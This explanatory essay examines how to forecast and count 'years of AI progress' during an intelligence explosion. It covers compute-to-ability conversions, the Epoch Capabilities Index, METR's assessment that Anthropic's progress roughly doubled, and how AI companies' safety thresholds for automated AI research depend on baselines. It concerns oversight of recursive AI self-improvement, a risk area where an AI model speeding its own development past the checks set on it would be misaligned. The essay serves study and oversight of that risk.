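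Greenblatt also chose a figure above 1 SD per OOM because his forecast begins after AI has automated AI research, and reaching that point would itself suggest that extra effective compute brings large returns. He thought the gain per OOM was probably much smaller for the models of 2025. On a virology test that compares models with experts, the best models rose from slightly below the median expert in June 2023 to 1.55 SDs above it in April 2025, or about 0.9 SDs a year. His figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM implies 1.4 SDs a year if effective compute grows 15x a year, which is his baseline.

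He calls the whole exercise more speculative than his usual work and says the figure of 1.2 has "huge error bars". His evidence also covers only small ranges. The exam comparison spans at most 1.5 OOMs, but he applies the result to six in the forecast. The estimates for copies and speed have even less support, since all four comparisons concern ability.

Forecasters can also translate an OOM into the length of task that AI can complete. METR measures this with the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched METR's results with estimates of training compute. Models with ten times the training compute had time horizons about five times as long, or 3.2 times as long in a comparison of just four GPT models. Software also improved between the models, so the fivefold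 figure overstates how much an OOM of effective compute lengthens the time horizon.

Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. Removing that share reduces the gain per OOM from 5x to about 2.4x. At that rate, six OOMs would extend an eight-hour time horizon to about eight months of full-time work, compared with about 60 years at the unadjusted 5x. Both results are only illustrations, because compute explained only part of the variation in the original data, which also lacked figures for several important reasoning models.

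### From the median researcher to the best

Greenblatt also describes a method that works from years of progress without using OOMs. A forecaster measures how long AI took to rise from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, then assumes that AI will keep improving at the same rate per year of progress. Suppose the rise took two years and automated research is about to bring five years of progress. AI will then improve by 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times the gap between the median employee and the best few researchers.

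He puts the median employee 1.5 SDs above the median of a field of 2 million people and the best few 4.5 SDs above it, a gap of 3 SDs. If AI crosses that gap in two years, five years of progress equal 2.5 gaps, or 7.5 SDs, which is close to the 7.2 he gets from OOMs. But the agreement depends on the two-year figure, which he chose as an example. Five years of progress would bring 15 SDs if AI crossed the gap in one year, and fewer than 4 if it took four years.

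This method has the advantage of using progress through the most relevant range of ability, but forecasters can't apply it until AI has crossed that range. They must also allow for any help AI gave its own developers along the way. The same approach works for any measure that seems likely to keep rising smoothly, such as how much progress a researcher gets out of a given amount of compute.

Other forecasters measure superintelligence against the gap between median and best human performance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over a company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. It defines artificial superintelligence the same way, but for virtually all intellectual tasks.

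Davidson and Houlden estimate that ASARA would need about six years of progress to become a superintelligent AI researcher. They assume that the median employee of a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world, which is 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the best, and they place a superintelligent researcher twice that distance above the best, or 6 OOMs. ASARA matches the average employee, which they place 2 OOMs below the best. It therefore has to improve by 8 OOMs of rank, or about 6 OOMs of effective compute by Greenblatt's conversion.

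The same conversion makes the shorter forecasts easier to interpret:

| Progress at 10x a year | Copies | Speed | Rank | SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30x | 2x | 8,000x | 3.6 |
| 6 years | 1,000x | 4x | 64 million x | 7.2 |
| 10 years | 100,000x | 9x | 10 trillion x | 12 |

Three years of progress would improve AI's rank by 3.9 OOMs. If AI started level with the average employee, the first 2 OOMs would bring it level with the best human researcher. The remaining 1.9 would put it about 0.6 gaps ahead, roughly a third of the way from the best human to a superintelligent researcher. If AI instead started level with the best human, as Forethought supposes when discussing the historical examples, it would finish 1.3 gaps ahead. How superhuman AI would be after three years of progress therefore depends heavily on its starting point, which the number of years doesn't specify.

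### Quantity, speed and quality in one number

Two software intelligence explosions could each bring six years of progress but produce very different AI. One might produce huge numbers of cheap systems no smarter than today's experts, and the other a few systems far more capable than any human. Greenblatt's conversion assumes a particular mixture of these two kinds of progress.

Tadepalli raises an objection similar to Ho and Whitfill's point about endless copies of GPT-2. The standard economic model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

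That is why his own model requires progress in both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the work it gets from each unit of compute). People still have to do every task that AI can't, and the tasks complement one another. If AI can do a share α of them, even unlimited AI labour can multiply human research output only by:

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. With half of the tasks automated, research output could rise at most about sixfold, however efficient AI became. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370-fold. Progress in efficiency alone would eventually reach such a limit. Progress in capability alone would also fail, because the same compute would have to cover more and more tasks.

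Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulated cases. A combined total could be high even while the weaker one was holding research back.

The objection is weaker in Forethought's scenario, where AI can already do every research task. Exchanging quality for quantity is also more reasonable within a single task than across a whole field. Tadepalli himself makes this exchange when he treats AI that performs a task very well as equivalent to AI that performs it adequately at low cost. Greenblatt's three separate figures also partly answer the objection, because anyone who doubts the value of extra copies can look only at the figures for speed and ability.

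### Uneven ability

AI doesn't improve at the same rate in every field. Chan and colleagues say it could become superhuman in narrow areas, such as mathematics and cyber operations, long before it becomes superhuman in general. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities, but none of the six met the standard it expects of employees.

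Part of the reason is that models learning mathematics and programming can make many attempts and quickly find out which ones worked. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to offer similar feedback, since AI agents can test a change and see whether it helps. Biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments, so several years of progress in AI research could bring much less progress in medicine.

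Unevenness also complicates converting time horizons into a share of automated work. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still requires people. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a year at that pace would leave people about 8% of the work that required them at the start of the year, or 37% at the lowest value he considers for the relevant parameter. But the calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Real systems fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones, and a few short tasks that AI can't do could hold up a research project.

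Greenblatt expects AI to be radically superhuman at some subtasks by the time it competes with top experts in a whole profession. He answers the worry that a weakness in one area could hold AI back by pointing out that a capable system usually has many routes to a goal, so it may be able to work around the weakness. This argument is more convincing for open-ended goals than for a particular job with one unavoidable step. Forethought's forecast also avoids much of the problem because it starts when AI can replace researchers completely, so AI will already have overcome any weakness that matters for AI research. The claim that AI would then be superhuman in other fields needs separate support.

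### Diminishing returns above human level

Being 6 SDs better than the best human may not be very useful in some fields. A perfect player can't beat another perfect player at noughts and crosses, and even the most intelligent forecaster can't predict a fair coin toss. Greenblatt suggests judging how useful extra skill is in each field by comparing people who are good at it with the very best. In AI research, the best scientists at a company achieve much more than the median ones with the same compute, so there is no sign that extra skill stops helping within the human range.

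The AI Futures model quantifies this using "research taste", meaning how much a researcher learns from each experiment by choosing and interpreting it well. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If each further SD kept multiplying taste by the same factor, a gain of 7.2 SDs would multiply it about 21 times. Twelve people answered a survey whose results implied that an SD near the top is worth about as much as one lower down. That supports a constant factor within the human range, but 7.2 SDs would take AI far past any human the respondents had met. The model itself caps taste.

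Even very useful intelligence might have slow effects outside computing. Chan and colleagues note that generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much if scientific experiments take time, factories need special materials and new products must comply with regulations. In that case, ten years of AI progress could happen in one year while other technologies advance far less. Better AI could shorten some of these delays by designing more informative experiments or simulating them. Greenblatt's 50% estimate allows for systems that quickly build more compute for simulations.

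### Gains that don't multiply

Adding up orders of magnitude over several years assumes that each year's gain multiplies the last. One online commenter questioned this by imagining a farm that grows ten times as many apples in the first year, ten times as many oranges in the second and ten times as many pears in the third. After three years, its total fruit harvest has grown tenfold, not a thousandfold.

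AI would resemble the farm if some improvements stopped mattering after a few years. For example, better filtering of training text may help small models but not larger ones that need all the text available. A technique for predicting text more accurately may contribute little once models learn most of their valuable skills through reinforcement learning. The commenter cited an experiment that compared the original transformer with a later version on the same data. Six years of improvements cut the compute needed by about 5x, or 1.3x a year, far less than the usual estimates of 3x to 4x a year.

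In reply, another participant argued that most major improvements keep working at larger scales, including the transformer itself, the Chinchilla correction and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some of Ho and colleagues' comparisons also found gains of about 4x a year lasting more than 18 months. The commenter's 5x is too low as a measure of all software progress because it leaves out mixture-of-experts designs and everything developers do after the main training run.

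If gains multiply only partly, that distorts a forecast in OOMs more than one in years. "Five years of progress" means as much improvement as five ordinary years would have brought, whether or not the gains in those years multiplied. The error arises when someone converts the five years into OOMs and then into SDs, using a rate that Greenblatt estimated from models released close together.

### New paradigms

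The largest forecasts raise a problem of definition. Forethought thinks a 30-fold speed-up would most likely come from a paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". A reader asked how this could happen, since effective compute rises by definition whenever AI becomes more capable. The only exception the reader could think of was a system that the old methods could not match with any amount of compute, which would make the increase infinite.

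Davidson answered that it depends on which methods serve as the standard. He imagined a paradigm in which doubling compute improves AI as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Two OOMs of progress in that paradigm would be between six and seven doublings, each worth three OOMs with today's methods. The same progress would therefore count as about 20 OOMs by today's standard, or 20 years of progress at 10x a year.

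The old standard is the consistent choice for counting years at recent rates, because those years also included some new methods, such as reasoning models. But if the old methods could never produce the new ability, dividing OOMs by the baseline gives an infinite number of years. The forecaster then has to estimate when people would have invented the new paradigm without automated research, and can't do that from measurements of effective compute.

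### Thinking for longer

Developers can also improve an AI's answers by giving it more compute while it works, which researchers call inference scaling. A model given more compute may match one from a later year, so inference scaling could look like years of progress. The size of the improvement depends on how difficult the task is.

One of the developers of the AI Futures model illustrated this with GPT-4 and GPT-5, which the model treats as 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) apart. Under one proposed exchange rate, an older model could make up those 4 OOMs with 6 OOMs of extra inference if the gain came from training on text, or with 2 OOMs if it came from reinforcement learning. In METR's tests, the rate depended on the length of the task. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, stopped improving at a time horizon of roughly ten minutes, however much text it generated, while GPT-5 reached more than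 two hours. GPT-5 offered little or no saving on ten-minute tasks, and may even have cost slightly more, but no practical amount of extra inference would have let GPT-4o match it on two-hour tasks.

The years of progress between the two models therefore made easy tasks hardly any cheaper and hard ones almost infinitely cheaper. An average over many tasks would hide both results. It would be most misleading when measuring an intelligence explosion, because the tasks that matter there are the ones existing AI can't do at any price.

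Inference scaling also affects how useful a given level of ability is. If an AI needs 100 times as much compute to do expert work, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the developer must supply the extra compute again for every task. The price of a given ability has tended to fall quickly, though. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched high scores by Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, on a test of software engineering while generating about a fifth as much text. The same amount of text cost up to 1.7 times as much with Opus 4.5, but the price of the same result still fell by about two thirds or more.

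## Can years of progress be counted as they happen?

Researchers can roughly count years of AI progress by tracking a score that combines many tests and comparing its recent rise with an earlier one. METR did this for Anthropic in its November 2026 assessment and concluded that the company was making about two years of past progress per year. The estimate is imprecise, since other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 years.

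### One scale for many tests

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates with the method Ho, Denain and colleagues used to estimate software progress. This method weighs each model's capability against the difficulty of the tests it took.

Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy test. Model B gets 88% on that test but only 50% on a harder one, where model C gets 88%. On an S-shaped curve of standard steepness, going from 50% to 88% takes 2 units of capability, so B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B. That puts C 4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test. C would get 98% on the easy test. The first 2 units raised the score on that test by 38 percentage points and the next 2 by only 10, but they are equal gains on the index.

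Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the scale so that two models get fixed scores. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, alongside Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. A day after publishing its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the wording to clarify that it had used an "internal fork" of ECI. AECI lets Anthropic score unreleased models, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

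### From a slope to a number of years

To look for an acceleration, an analyst picks a model at which the trend may have changed, then fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. Dividing the slopes gives the count:

years of past progress per calendar year = later slope ÷ earlier slope

If the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, each calendar year brings two years of progress at the old rate.

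This assumes that equal gains on the index are equal amounts of progress, so going from 130 to 145 counts as much as going from 145 to 160. Using smaller points throughout the scale wouldn't affect the comparison, because it would raise both slopes by the same factor. But the comparison can mislead if a point represents less progress at some levels than at others. Suppose the index rises from 130 to 145 in one year and from 145 to 175 in the next. If a better scale gave half as many points for the same improvement above 145, both gains would be 15 points and the acceleration would disappear.

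Ho, Denain and colleagues' model offers some support for the assumption. Capability in their model rises by the same amount each time training compute grows by a given factor, so equal index gains correspond to equal numbers of OOMs of effective compute. A ratio of slopes would then mean the same as a forecaster's years of progress at a baseline rate. But the researchers assumed this relationship between compute and capability, and they estimated its strength from Llama models that were far less capable than the best models of 2026.

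The scale is also least reliable at the top, where analysts look for an acceleration. On the curve in the example above, going from 98% to 99% is as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%. Once a model does well on most tests, a few badly written questions can therefore change its score considerably. Most of the tests in AECI were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. METR has the same difficulty with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

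### Two answers from the same model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with AECI scores far above its earlier trend. It calculated the acceleration with the trend split at two different models, and the results appear in *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online essay about the release:

| Model at which the trend is split | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
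|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later one more than doubles. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February and Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the later slope in the second calculation is based on about two months of progress. An analyst who splits a trend just before an unusually high score will almost always find a large acceleration.

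The essay's title comes from multiplying those two months by 4.28, which gives 8.6 months of past progress. A more direct method gives a smaller figure. The essay puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, judging by eye from Anthropic's graph. Those 8 points would have taken about six months at the old pace instead of two, so the speed-up was about threefold. The estimate for the same two models is therefore 3 or 4.28 depending on the method, and including slightly older models lowers it to 1.86.

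Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the old trend. This made Mythos Preview look more like a single jump than the start of a faster pace. The jump may have come from more training compute, since leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of models. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret. The essay concludes that the jump was probably an outlier.

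### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November, METR had more models to work with, including some that Anthropic had not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

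METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on Anthropic's records and dated each of these models by when most employees could use it. These dates affect the count because, when scores rise 29 points a year, moving a model's date by one month shifts it more than 2 points relative to the trend line.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It reached these estimates:

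| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption that equal gains on the index are equal progress. The wider range comes from changing what the analysis assumes about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The wider range runs from Anthropic's progress having barely accelerated to its having nearly tripled in speed.

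METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to popular tests, which would make their scores misleading instead. METR also noted that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would raise the multiple even if nothing unusual happened afterwards.

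All these figures describe what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the figures apply to more complicated work. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

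METR's overall judgement rests on more than the index, but readers can't check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on how much of the acceleration came from software. METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team did not fully agree, and the estimate of about 2x is the view of most members.

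Some features of the arrangement could have affected METR's independence. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

### A jump or a faster trend

The year to October 2026 could have brought two years of progress without doubling the pace for the following year. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and rose 30 in the latest year, but 6 of those points came from a one-time jump. The jump counts toward that year's progress but not toward the continuing trend, which is 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old one.

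Anthropic's data may fit this pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter on LessWrong redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview. The points fitted well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if Mythos Preview was assumed to take ten weeks to start speeding up research. The commenter suspected that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2x. These fits are informal, and the commenter warned that the apparent pattern might be noise.

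Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace, which could explain the scores if only public models were counted. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. So the best evidence that the faster pace has lasted comes from models that only Anthropic can test.

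### Which companies sped up, and when

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration across the whole industry using four measures of capability: ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a definite date, instead of choosing one place to split the trend. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted models released over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against curves that fit past data well only because an analyst shaped them to.

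Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described them best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error. In one calendar year,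 models may make two or three years of progress in those subjects but only one in others.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, posted by the blogger nostalgebraist after METR's report, uses the same history to challenge the usual interpretation of METR's result. It points out that the industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because of an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and pulled ahead. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry's pace did not double twice. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

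The objection fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4x for all developers, since including companies that had already accelerated would make the bend in late 2025 look smaller. METR also partly agrees with the objection and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about why Anthropic's faster pace continued. OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, when AI agents could do little of the research, so a lasting acceleration doesn't by itself prove that AI caused it. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

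An industry can also appear to accelerate when a different company takes the lead. Benjamin Todd found this pattern in AI revenue in spring 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, and total revenue growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

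An example shows the size of this effect. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5x every year, and another starts with 10% and grows 10x, total revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing at its old rate once it earned most of the revenue. If it did, that would be an acceleration for AI as a whole.

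### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress counts as an intelligence explosion only if AI causes the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. Anthropic staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

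METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, which removes one simple explanation. But Anthropic may still have given its researchers more compute for experiments, which Tadepalli believes would reduce AI's share to less than half. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. AI was mostly making human researchers faster.

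Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7x. Two calculations give about that number. AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9 times the old rate, and crediting AI with 80% of that increase gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Crediting AI with 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8 = 1.74. The second method is more natural if the causes multiply each other's effects, as more researchers and better tools might.

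Applying the logarithmic method to the range METR considered plausible shows how uncertain the 1.7x is:

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI if its share is 50% | Pace due to AI if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x |

Lifland and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures model, had not expected AI to speed up progress to a pace of 1.7x so early. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they name METR's report as the biggest single reason. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best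 human researchers working without AI.

The model's forecast dates depend on both the pace of progress and how fast that pace is changing. Among runs that reach a pace of 1.7x in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Among the subset that also have a pace of 1.2x in May, the median is later, because the pace grew more slowly than in a typical run that reaches 1.7x. Measuring that growth requires two counts made only months apart, and the error in each could be larger than the difference between them.

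### A baseline that moves

Once AI speeds up research, any baseline that includes recent progress also includes AI's contribution. If the pace of progress doubled every year for three years, an analyst who always used the previous year as the baseline would report two years of progress each year and miss the explosion as it happened. Measured against the pace before the doubling began, those three years would bring two, four and eight years of progress.

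METR's baseline has fixed dates, but news reports can easily leave them out. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes Anthropic as developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also quotes METR's comparison, that the past year brought as much progress on tests as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. The two descriptions match only if the pace was steady through those two years. If a report in late 2027 again finds that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as a year earlier, that will be four times the pace of METR's baseline.

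Even METR's baseline includes some help from AI, because researchers already used AI to write code in 2024 and 2025. If that help made progress 1.1 times as fast on average, the measured 1.9x would be about 2.1x compared with research by people alone.

Forecasters can also count the same AI help twice if their baseline moves. Suppose someone expects full automation to make progress five times as fast as it was with human researchers only. If AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, full automation would multiply the current pace by only 5 ÷ 1.7 = 2.9. Multiplying the current pace by five would give 8.5 times the human-only pace, which counts the 1.7x speedup twice.

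The error from counting AI's help twice grows with the help AI already gives. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. A forecast would then have been 15% to 30% too high, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. At 1.7x, it would be 70% too high.

Forecasts in orders of magnitude (OOMs) need the same correction when converted into years. If effective compute grew 10x a year before AI helped much, progress 1.7 times as fast means growth of about 50x a year. A gain of six OOMs is then six years of progress at the old rate but only 3.5 at the new one. Both figures are correct, but the six-year figure is easier to interpret because readers know how much AI improved in the years before the acceleration.

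### Thresholds that depend on a count

AI companies have built such counts into their safety policies, so the choice of baseline can decide whether a company has crossed one of its own limits. The policies use different baselines:

| Policy | Baseline | Pace that meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Average progress from 2018 to 2024 | Two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Progress in 2024 | A generation of models in a fifth of the time |
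| Anthropic, July 2026 | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Two years of progress in one, plausibly because of AI |

The July 2026 wording removes one problem with a moving baseline, since later progress driven by AI can't raise it. But someone still has to decide when AI began to contribute much. The policy also uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, while METR uses a trend over 19 months. If Anthropic had kept up a pace 20% above that trend for long enough to count as sustained, METR's 1.9x would be about 1.6x under the policy.

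Anthropic's public position changed over about three months. In August 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated AI research, and the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

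METR's criticism went beyond the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The company then wrote, in the document it filed to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra quoted the phrase in early November and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

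This disagreement may come partly from how people combine the threshold's two conditions, that the pace doubles and that AI is the plausible cause. If the pace reaches 2x and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, both conditions are arguably met. But the September document refers to a doubling attributable to AI, which could mean that AI's contribution alone must reach 2x. By that standard, Lifland and colleagues' 1.7x would be too low. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, so it need not wait for the index to confirm one.

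OpenAI set its threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. One sign that AI self-improvement had reached the highest level was a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace had to last for several months. This amounts to five years of progress at the 2024 pace in each calendar year, far above Anthropic's threshold of two.

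Using 2024 as the baseline fixes the date, but OpenAI's pace changed during that year. If it doubled when reasoning models arrived, as the ECI scores suggest, then five times the late-2024 pace is ten times the early-2024 pace. The example of o1 and o3 points to the later pace, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Comparing model generations avoids the need for an index, but the company still has to judge when a new model improves on the last by as much as o3 improved on o1.
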